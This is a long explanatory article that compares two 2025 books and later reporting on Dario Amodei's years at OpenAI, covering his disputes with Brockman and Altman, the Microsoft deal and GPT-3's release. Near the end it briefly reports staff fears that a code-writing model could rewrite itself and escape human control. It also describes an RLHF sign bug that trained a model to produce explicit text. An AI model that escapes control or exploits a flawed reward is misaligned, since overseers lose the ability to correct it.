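# Empire of AI and The Optimist on Dario Amodei's years at OpenAI

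## The two books and how their authors know what they report

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, safely and for everyone's benefit. Dario Amodei, who had led the research behind OpenAI's language models, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. Seven former OpenAI leaders, including the Amodeis, then founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

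The journalists Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI*, and Keach Hagey (2025), in *The Optimist*, both describe this split. Both books came out on 20 May 2025, and Amodei is a secondary figure in each. Few people witnessed the meetings, private promises and staff reviews where much of the quarrel took place, so the value of each account depends a good deal on who spoke to its author and which documents she saw.

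### The people and the order of events

The fullest account of how the parties met is in Hagey's Wall Street Journal article of March 2026, which is separate from her book and was republished by To Vima. In early 2016 Dario Amodei, an AI researcher at Google with a doctorate in biophysics, lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Daniela, then a young executive at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, lived there too. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and expected value to decide how to do the most good and that counts AI catastrophe among its priorities. Brockman, one of Stripe's earliest employees, knew Daniela from work and began to spend time at the house. He had already tried and failed to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team. Several of the people who later fell out had therefore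 been friends or housemates first, and Karnofsky created a family tie between OpenAI's staff and directors when he joined its board and married Daniela.

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman spent the early years running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, while Musk supplied most of OpenAI's money.

Dario joined in mid-2016. Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took his place. Brockman recruited Daniela, who worked on engineering management and hiring and later co-led the language project. In 2019 Altman became chief executive, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2, and Microsoft became its main investor. Late that year, Altman agreed to make Dario vice president of research. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and from June outside developers could pay to use it through an interface (the API) without receiving the model itself. The departures, which Hao calls "The Divorce",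 came at the end of the year. Her term for the staff allied with Dario on safety and research is the AI safety contingent; they are called "Amodei's group" below.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid, and he was back within days. Both books build towards the firing, and both draw on sources whose later accounts of 2016–2020 were influenced by it.

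### Two aims, two bodies of evidence

Hao's subject is the AI industry as a whole. In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, taken from her prologue, she likens AI companies to the European colonial empires. She says they take resources that are not theirs (artists' work, people's online data, land, energy, water), exploit the labour of the people who clean and sort the data, and justify their expansion by the need to beat rival empires. She grants that they do not practise the same overt violence. OpenAI is her leading case, but she also mentions Anthropic, then close to a deal valuing it at $60 billion, among the firms growing rich. Hao does not think that Amodei's group took the true mission with it when it left OpenAI, so she does not have that reason to favour its version of the split.

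Published figures for Hao's interviews vary, partly because some writers have mistaken 300 interviews for 300 people. The host of Downstream, a British interview programme, gave the most exact breakdown when he introduced her, citing 300 interviews with 260 people, including 150 interviews with 90 present and past OpenAI employees. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, counts more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, and adds that Hao drew on company memos and messages from Slack, the workplace chat service.

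Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote a biography of Altman that covers his childhood in St. Louis, his location-sharing start-up Loopt, Y Combinator, OpenAI and the firing. Her publisher, Norton, says the book is based on "more than two hundred interviews", including with Altman himself. Comparing that total with Hao's 300 is not very informative, because many of Hagey's interviews must concern Altman's family and earlier companies, and many of Hao's were with data workers in Kenya or activists in Chile. Norton does not say how many OpenAI insiders Hagey interviewed, which is the relevant number for Amodei's years there.

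### Who had access

In 2019, OpenAI let Hao observe its work for several days and interview its leaders, including Altman and Brockman, according to TWiT, a technology podcast network. She then wrote a profile of the company for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI apparently disliked the profile and, according to Deck, refused to speak with her for three years.

OpenAI at first agreed to cooperate with Hao on her book. In a Mashable interview, reposted in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), she said that talks went on for almost six months, during which she avoided contacting employees directly. When she ran short of time and began emailing them, the company withdrew its agreement. She suspects that the emails annoyed the company and that it had other authors to choose from. She said the refusal made it harder to reflect OpenAI's perspective accurately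 but also pushed her to report more aggressively. NPR (2025), which also interviewed Hao, noted that Altman had not given her an interview for the book and that OpenAI had not answered a request for comment.

Before publication, Altman wrote on X that several books about him and OpenAI were coming and that "we only participated in two", the ones by Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He said that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying to. He did not name Hao. According to Creative Collaboration's repost, she said that interest from journalists rose afterwards.

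It is unclear whether the Amodeis spoke to either author. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* credits Hagey with access to Altman and "many of the main characters in his story", but does not list them. Hagey names no interviewees in her 2026 article. In 2019, while Amodei still worked at OpenAI, Brockman talked to Hao for the magazine profile, but that does not show that he answered her later questions about the split.

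### What access does to the two accounts

The Economist's reviewer calls *The Optimist* "the authorised version", though "no hagiography", and thinks Hao's distance gave her account "more bite". In the reviewer's view, Hagey explains away some of Altman's conduct as dislike of conflict and the ordinary haste of Silicon Valley. Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission, but she also criticises the heads of rival firms, and she treats people who warn of AI catastrophe and people who want to speed AI up as two sides of the same coin. The reviewer thinks she takes the colonial comparison too far, but finds her concerns about Altman valid on the evidence of both books.

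In his *Book Review* for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, Shakeel Hashim reaches a similar view of the reporting. He prefers *The Optimist* as a book and objects at length to Hao's polemics, which he finds scattered and one-sided. But he calls her reporting "exemplary" and writes that she corroborates, and often expands on, virtually everything in Hagey's book.

That agreement deserves some weight because OpenAI treated the two authors so differently, but less than it would if their sources were known to be independent. OpenAI had about 60 employees in 2017, so both reporters probably spoke to some of the same people about its early leadership disputes. Where one person told both of them the same thing, the second book does not corroborate the first. Readers usually cannot tell when this happened, because both authors protect many of their sources. Hao attributes judgements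 of Altman to "several senior OpenAI executives" or a former Y Combinator founder. In Hagey's book, the defence of him as moral but conflict-averse comes from a Y Combinator partner whom Hashim's review does not name. Some of the evidence is also second-hand, including one of the harshest descriptions of Altman in *The Optimist*, which Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly gave to the board member Helen Toner.

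Access makes the plainest difference in how the books handle denials. Hagey could put an accusation to Altman and print his reply. Hashim thinks she was sometimes too quick to let that reply stand as the last word, above all on the exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. Hao, on the same episode, sets out to show that Altman lied. She had told OpenAI at the start that she wanted to give it every opportunity to challenge criticisms, but the company chose not to take part. So when she reports a charge against Altman without an answer from him, that is only weak evidence that he had none. Conversely, Hagey's book may include Altman's explanation of a quarrel with Amodei partly because Altman was available to give it.

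Haggstrom (2025), in *On Sam Altman*, complained that despite the author's access, Altman stays "an opaque and distant character" in *The Optimist*, and that the supporting figures are just as distant. He found little in the OpenAI chapters that was new to people who follow AI closely. This is a minority opinion among the published reviews. The Economist put *The Optimist* on its list of the best books of 2025 so far, and *Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle Award and the Los Angeles Times Book Award.

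### The water figure

A serious error in *Empire of AI* came to light after publication. It does not concern Amodei, but it is a fair test of how the book handles evidence. In a chapter on the environmental costs of AI, Hao wrote that a data center Google proposed for Cerrillos, a community near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as its whole population consumed. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, argued in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that the key number was a thousand times too large. WIRED (2025) reported that Hao acknowledged the mistake that November and publicly thanked him.

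Hao (2025) published a full correction on 17 December. She had relied on a Chilean government document that gave residential water use in litres when its figures were really in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. With the units put right, the comparison runs as follows:

- Google's environmental report allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year.
- The people of Cerrillos used 5,097,946,720 litres in 2019.
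- The ratio is 1.045.

In the new sentence, the factor of a thousand is therefore gone, and the data center may use more water than the roughly 88,000 residents. Hao accepted that a sense-check would have caught the problem, and it would have, because the uncorrected figure works out to about 58 litres per resident a year, less than a glass a day. The corrected figure works out to about 159 litres per resident a day.

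Part of the disagreement remains. Google's permit allows it to draw at most 169 litres a second, and Masley estimates that it would actually use about 22 percent as much water as the city. Hao kept the maximum because, she says, researchers have not agreed on how far to discount it and companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in the Spanish region of Aragon. Her wording, "could use", is accurate for the permit but may well mislead readers about ordinary operation. She also changed a second passage, which said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water worldwide by 2027. That estimate was for water withdrawn, some of which returns to its source.

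Hao failed to catch an implausible number, then explained the cause and printed the arithmetic. It is debatable how far this should lower a reader's confidence in her chapters on OpenAI. The mistake came from one official document, and no interviewee misled her. But an outsider could find it because the document was public and the units could be checked, and nobody who wasn't there can check a 2020 conversation between executives in the same way.

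### Evidence since the books

Some better evidence has since appeared. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed a shared plan to keep the lab a non-profit, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person federal jury found that Musk had filed too late. The jury therefore did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal.

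The exhibits matter more than the verdict for the history of OpenAI. Lawyers showed the jury emails, diary entries and text messages, and former directors, including Toner, testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness. A diary entry from 2017 is less subject to hindsight than an interview from 2024, and a witness under oath risks more by lying than an unnamed source does. But the two sides chose their exhibits to argue over Musk's claims, and Amodei's quarrel with his colleagues was a side issue.

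Hagey's article of March 2026 deals with the quarrel directly. She bases it on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. She notes that many of the details had not been published before, which is one reason to treat the article separately from *The Optimist*. When her sources spoke, Anthropic was suing the Trump administration after losing the right to do business with the Pentagon, Altman had just announced a deal for classified work there, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. People on each side therefore had a motive to present the history in their own favour. The version published in To Vima also describes what Amodei and Brockman privately felt at various points, without identifying the source.

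The Optimist is best supported where it draws on documents written at the time, such as an email that Altman sent to the board in November 2019 and a long memo from Amodei's last weeks at the company. Its account of a shouting match a few months after that email is less well supported. Hagey places Altman, the two Amodeis and an executive she does not name in the conference room, so her account must have come from one of them, from someone they told, or from someone within earshot.

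## The disputes with Brockman and Altman over leadership and credit

The detailed account of Amodei's quarrels with Brockman and Altman up to March 2020 comes from Hagey's 2026 article, as republished in To Vima. That article, not *The Optimist* as stated above, is also the source for the November 2019 email, the shouting match and the memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI. Hagey includes no on-the-record reply from anyone involved in these episodes. Some replies appeared in April 2026 in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long New Yorker investigation of Altman, which the blogger thezvi quoted at length in *OpenAI #16*.

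The two books are more useful on how Altman generally handled conflict. According to Transformer's review of *The Optimist*, Hagey writes that Altman would not deal with conflict between his executives, especially when Brockman was involved, but this mostly concerns the events that led to Altman's firing in 2023. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao reports that Amodei believed Altman habitually told people what they wanted to hear, won their agreement, and left them to discover the truth too late. Her example is the Microsoft deal, not a quarrel with Brockman.

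### Early disagreements, 2016 and 2017

In early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, he, Brockman and Karnofsky argued at the group house about the right way to build AI. Brockman said that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to inform all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish predictions to the public. Amodei said it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. According to Hagey's article, Brockman concluded that the two did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI, and years later he came to see this disagreement as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

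Brockman's conclusion goes further than the words Hagey reports. Telling the government first does not rule out telling the public afterwards, and Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on what AI may do to society. Hagey explains how Brockman understood the conversation but not what Amodei or Karnofsky meant, so the anecdote may well favour Brockman's side.

The dismissals of 2017 did more damage. Universe, a project to train AI agents to play games and use computers as people do, was floundering. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and their important contribution. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Hagey writes that Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

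Musk supplied most of the money and asked for the list, so it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to Brockman and Sutskever. Hagey does not report what either man thought of the cuts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Brockman later testified that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. That testimony is consistent with Musk having driven the dismissals, but it concerns a different incident, and Brockman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit when he gave it.

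### Selling AGI to governments

In the autumn of 2017 Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy. The adviser proposed to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could coordinate between AI companies, and eventually between those companies and the US government, to work towards an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilise the world order. Hagey writes that Amodei thought the idea tantamount to treason and considered quitting.

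Hagey says that OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly. Farrow and Marantz make it sound much more serious. In the passages that thezvi quotes, they cite several participants and documents from the time, and report that executives grew increasingly excited about what staff called the "countries plan" and raised it with at least one potential donor. OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about leaving. Page Hedley, a former employee who is probably the adviser in Hagey's story, told Farrow and Marantz that the risk of losing staff always weighed more with Altman than the risk of a war between great powers, though Hedley was guessing at Altman's motives.

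The accounts also differ on the plan's purpose. In Hagey's version, Brockman wanted to sell to all the rival powers so that none would gain an advantage. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma", in which every country had to fund OpenAI because refusing while others paid would be dangerous. Brockman could have had both aims, but Clark's version is far less flattering to him, and Clark went on to co-found Anthropic.

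Brockman says he was not serious. thezvi finds that hard to reconcile with the reporting, and documents from the time and a conversation with a donor are better evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders really considered the plan than a denial made more than eight years later. That evidence does not show whether Brockman would have gone through with it. Amodei does not seem to have made up his alarm after leaving, because other employees threatened to quit over the same plan.

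### Altman's two promises

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman met Amodei, and they agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Then, at a meeting about reporting lines, Brockman mentioned that Altman had assured him and Sutskever that they could remove Altman if they came to think he was running the lab badly. According to Hagey, Amodei felt that this conflicted with Altman's promise to him.

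Whether Altman's two promises conflicted depends on what "in charge" meant. If Amodei only wanted to keep Brockman and Sutskever from managing the lab day to day, Altman could keep both promises. If Amodei wanted to keep them from having the final say, Altman had broken his word, because people who can remove the leader have much power over what the leader does. The second reading seems closer to Amodei's purpose, though the power was informal. OpenAI's board appointed its chief executive, so the arrangement would have worked only if Altman had left voluntarily.

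The evidence is much better for Altman's promise to Brockman and Sutskever than for his promise to Amodei. Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by thezvi, describe a secret handshake deal in which Altman received the title of chief executive and agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary, and they say all three men confirmed the pact. Altman disputes that description and says he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman says Altman volunteered to step down if he and Sutskever both ever asked, that they objected, and that the offer was "purely altruistic". Hagey's unnamed sources are the only evidence for the promise to Amodei, and she prints no comment on it from Altman.

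This episode fits well with Hao's account of Altman as a man who told everyone what they wanted to hear. But Altman had just taken over a lab that had lost its main backer, and he needed all three men to stay. Amodei learned of the pact when Brockman mentioned it in a meeting, so Brockman, at least, does not seem to have been hiding it from him.

### The fight over the language project

Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, laid the groundwork for the company's GPT models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Amodei's safety researchers had been teaching AI systems through human feedback, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips, and that he wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with it. Radford's first model was too limited for that, so he and Amodei worked together to build larger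 ones. Amodei therefore had a research reason to care who worked on the project, apart from his feelings about Brockman.

The account of what happened when Brockman asked to join comes from Hagey's article. She doesn't date the fight, but Amodei was still research director at the time, so it came before his promotion in late 2019.

Dario Amodei did not want Brockman involved in the project at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei to let him in. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman he could not work on it. Altman then asked her whether there was any way to include Brockman, and she offered to step down as head rather than accept him. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

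Dario Amodei then took the matter to a staff meeting, where he listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified because he felt the executives were using his preferences to fight a proxy war. Brockman and Altman eventually gave way, reluctantly, and Brockman stayed off the project.

Amodei's side won, although Altman had wanted Brockman on the project. The episode is hard to describe simply as Altman favouring an old ally, because he pushed for Brockman but backed off when Daniela offered to step down, and conceded after her brother had made the quarrel public inside the company. It does not reflect especially well on Amodei either. Hagey does not say that he misrepresented what Radford wanted, but he used a colleague's private preference against Brockman in front of the staff. She reports only one of Amodei's "numerous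 reasons", Radford's unwillingness to work with Brockman, so a reader cannot judge the others. She also does not explain why Brockman thought he should be on the project.

Amodei and Brockman both wanted OpenAI to build bigger language models, but they disagreed over who should do the work and, increasingly, over who should be known for it. Hao reports that when Amodei later proposed to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of the most powerful chips then available, many researchers were sceptical, but Brockman, Sutskever and Altman all supported him.

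### Credit and the November 2019 email

Hagey writes that Amodei told people Altman underplayed his role. It annoyed him that Brockman discussed the OpenAI charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, on a podcast, since Amodei had contributed more to it. The same year, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, Brockman said that he and Altman were going to see Barack Obama. Amodei was angry that they had left him out.

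Hagey treats the Obama meeting as a slight to Amodei, and perhaps it was only that. But Amodei had argued in 2016 that governments should hear about sensitive AI developments before the public did, so he might reasonably have objected to missing a conversation with even a former president. It is unclear from her article how much of his anger was about policy and how much was about status, and quite possibly he could not have separated the two himself.

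In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed and set out the terms in an email to the board that November. Amodei would report directly to Altman and receive the same PR treatment as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when others wanted to pursue them.

This email is the best single piece of evidence in Hagey's account. It shows that Amodei's complaints about credit were serious enough for Altman to include publicity in the terms of a promotion. It also shows that there was a grievance against Amodei, because Altman asked him to stop disparaging other people's projects, which Hagey does not identify. But Altman wrote the email, and Amodei may have understood the bargain differently.

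In Hao's book, the promotion comes soon after OpenAI's leaders backed Amodei's plan for GPT-3. The two accounts are compatible, since he may have asked for the promotion when his standing in the company was highest.

### The accusation of plotting

The truce lasted a few months. According to Hagey's article, Altman then called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another top executive, so Daniela called her in, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout at him.

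Farrow and Marantz had notes that Amodei kept. In the passage thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that Altman claimed to have it on "good authority" that the siblings were plotting a coup, and that Daniela "lost it" and fetched the executive, who denied having said anything. Someone briefed on the exchange told the reporters that it ended with Altman saying "I didn't even say that" and Daniela answering "You just said that." Altman told the magazine that he remembered the meeting somewhat differently and had accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

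Altman accepts that he made an accusation, but accounts differ on what he accused them of and whether he denied his own words a moment later. "Political behavior" would fairly describe organising complaints to the board, as in Hagey's version, but would be a rather weak term for a coup. There is less evidence for the denial, which is the more damaging part. The witness whom Farrow and Marantz quote had heard about the exchange and may not have been in the room, and Hagey's sources are anonymous. Her account and the notes agree closely, but both could come from the Amodeis.

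Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) lists Amodei among the OpenAI staff who compiled memos about Altman's alleged deceptions. Notes kept for that purpose can be accurate about each incident and still omit the occasions when Altman behaved well. Farrow and Marantz themselves wrote that neither Amodei's collection nor Sutskever's contained a smoking gun.

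Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that the siblings described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The passage, which Fortune (2025) later picked up, is about the Microsoft deal and GPT-3. Still, anyone who believed that Altman had denied saying something he had just said would understandably call this "gaslighting".

None of these accounts settles whether the Amodeis were organising complaints. They denied it at the meeting, and the executive did not support Altman's story. Hao reports that Dario and others discussed their concerns about Altman with individual board members, but she places those talks in the run-up to their departure from OpenAI, and it is normal for a senior employee to take a concern to a director.

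### The peer reviews of March 2020

By March 2020 relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela Amodei, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela wrote a long, point-by-point reply. The fight became so intense, Hagey reports, that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

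Both sides had understandable grievances. Daniela had kept Brockman off the company's most promising project, and a rule or procedure can look like a pretext to the person it excludes. She was reading criticism that Altman had approved in advance, in an exercise he had set up to reduce the tension. Publishing the two written reviews could show which processes Brockman meant and how Daniela defended them. Hagey quotes neither review, and she quotes only three words from the exchange, all of them Altman's.

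### What Sutskever said under oath

On 1 October 2025, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever for most of a day. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the transcript had since become public. Much of the questioning concerned a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 to persuade them to remove Altman. The memo's section on "pitting people against each other" included the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", under which Sutskever wrote that Altman had taken no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

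OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he blamed Altman for what Amodei was trying to do. Sutskever answered that, as he recalled, he was faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. Asked whether the conditions were fair, he said he did not know them precisely enough, but his overall sense was that they were not and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

When the lawyer asked Sutskever who told him that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Mira Murati, he said Murati. The lawyer did not ask the same question about the passage on Dario. Sutskever was a party to that conflict, so he presumably saw some of it himself. But he also testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and that it had not occurred to him to check her information with others he named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge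 for matters like this".

His testimony is therefore good evidence of what he believed and wrote in 2023, but weaker evidence of what Amodei demanded. He also gives no date for the demands, which could have been made during the fight over the language project or during the talks in late 2020 about whether Amodei would stay. In Hagey's article, Amodei refuses to work with Brockman, which is not quite the same as asking Altman to fire him.

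Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because putting Amodei in charge of all research would have threatened his own position as chief scientist, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. But his testimony about Altman's indecision is useful, because he thought Amodei was in the wrong and still blamed Altman for not telling Amodei so. Amodei, who had wanted Altman to keep Brockman out, also complained that he could not rely on what Altman told him, so he and Sutskever seem to have been dissatisfied with Altman for similar reasons even though they were opponents in the dispute.

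Sutskever wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman, which might contain more about these years. He testified that his lawyers had a copy, but Musk's lawyers complained at the end of the session that they themselves had no copy.

### Brockman and Altman in their own words

Fortune (2026) reports that Altman, questioned under oath by Musk's lawyer, rejected the testimony of witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This general denial does not help settle the disputes over the conference room or the 2018 promise. His remark to The New Yorker about "political behavior" is more informative, although he did not make it under oath.

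In September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman talked at length about Stripe, the founding of OpenAI and the crisis of 2023, which he attributed to "interpersonal tensions" that the company had not dealt with early enough. The interview did not cover Amodei, the language project or the reviews of 2020, so Brockman's account of those episodes is still missing.

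## The disputes over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3

Amodei and Altman agreed that OpenAI should build much larger language models, but disagreed about who should get to use them and on what terms. The question first arose during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft and came up again a year later, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

### What Altman promised Microsoft

Microsoft took months to decide on the deal. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, which Ellen quotes in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, the last holdout was Bill Gates, who cared little for OpenAI's video-game and robotics work and wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

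凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, gives another explanation for the delay: Amodei's safety team feared that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet begun to train, might turn out to be AGI, and this fear held up the investment for months. Both explanations may be right. If so, Microsoft was coming around to investing because of language models that Amodei's researchers had helped build, while his own team was slowing the deal down.

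Hao reports that Amodei's group relied on Altman's account of the terms and later discovered that he had promised Microsoft access to more of OpenAI's technology than they had understood. They feared that these commitments would make it very hard to withhold a model that proved unsafe. According to Hao, Altman had made the deal "a foregone conclusion".

The public announcement was much vaguer. In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) said that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Brockman, who signed the post, did not explain which technologies he meant or whether OpenAI could refuse. Two days later he told Fortune by email that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would not license anything contrary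 to its mission (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

If Brockman described the contract accurately, OpenAI could legally have withheld an unsafe model. But the companies did not disclose the exact terms, and he was defending the deal to a reporter. OpenAI would also have found it harder to use a right to refuse against Microsoft, which supplied all its computing. According to Kahn, Microsoft also held a significant minority stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm and a right, not yet used, to a seat on the non-profit's board. So the group's fear was reasonable even if Brockman was right, though it concerned pressure from Microsoft more than legal obligation.

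The deal did include one strong safeguard. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access if its board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019. It lasted, with changes, until April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). It would not have applied to a dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

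### The power to block a merger

Farrow and Marantz describe a different broken promise. OpenAI's charter has a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project close to AGI and start helping it. In the passage thezvi quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. He told the reporters that 80 percent of the charter had just been betrayed. They write that Altman denied the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him, and that Amodei then made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

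Kevin Roose gives a somewhat different account in a September 2026 article in The Atlantic, for which he interviewed more than 150 people. According to 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of the article, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, and Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. The two accounts could describe different weeks of the same negotiation. But Altman appears much less deceptive in Roose's account, where he openly reported Microsoft's refusal, than in the other, where he accepted the demand and then denied what was in the contract.

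Amodei's figure of 80 percent looks like an exaggeration. Microsoft's veto threatened the most likely way of carrying out the promise, which was for one lab to acquire the other. But the veto still allowed OpenAI to stop competing, or to share its research with a safer rival.

The merger provision also differs from the promise Hao describes, which concerned access to technology. The reports agree that Amodei learned of important terms late and blamed Altman for it, but Farrow and Marantz do not confirm the term that alarmed Hao's sources. Farrow and Marantz drew on Amodei's notes, which ran to more than 200 pages, according to Tech Brew.

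### Scale and secrecy

The group worried so much about access because it thought OpenAI had found a simple recipe. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute", which has been summarised as arguing that machine intelligence is basically a function of scale. GPT-2 seemed to support this, because as it got better at predicting the next word, it also improved at language tasks with little obvious connection to prediction. Amodei's team then worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the amount of data and computing power used to train it and its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it).

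A competitor with enough money and chips would need few of OpenAI's technical secrets once it knew that making the model bigger worked. Hao reports that people at OpenAI feared both rival companies and hostile states, and that Amodei wrote strategy papers on a computer kept off the network. 凤凰网's translation says he habitually wrote memos on this computer and gave colleagues printed copies. He also pressed for reviews of research that might be dangerous to publish, and made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private while OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share their work.

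Altman had similar worries. Hao writes that he grew increasingly concerned about corporate espionage and that he restricted access to the company's data. The two men were therefore not really divided over secrecy towards outsiders, although Amodei's private channels presumably kept things from colleagues too.

The precautions did not work very well, and Amodei's own circle was partly responsible. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead on the safety side, moved to Google's lab DeepMind in October 2019. In a passage that Ellen quotes, Hao reports that Irving brought a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models, and soon circulated it at DeepMind. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and others publicly released a paper on the scaling laws. Ellen calls this reckless for people who wanted more time to work on safety. Researchers normally publish their work, but doing so here is hard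 to reconcile with writing memos on an isolated computer.

Hao also reports that GPT-3's skill at writing code alarmed the safety staff, because a program that could write good code might rewrite its own and escape human control. GPT-3 itself was unlikely to do this, since it returned text in reply to a prompt and that setup gave it no access to its own parameters. The fear was more reasonable as a worry about later models.

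### Checking the story of the flipped sign

Hao also describes a mishap with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A flipped sign reversed the process, and overnight the model learned to produce obscene text. The story can be checked against the researchers' own account of such a bug in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Amodei is one of the paper's eight authors.

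They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage, and trained a second model to predict those choices. They then adjusted the language model to maximise

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the predicted human rating, π is the probability that the model in training gives a piece of text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from ordinary language, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

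While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the resulting expression, −r + β log(π/ρ), rewards the model both for earning bad ratings and for abandoning normal language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for abandoning normal language, which returned the second term to its original sign. The result, −r − β log(π/ρ), rewarded fluent text that people would hate. The human raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

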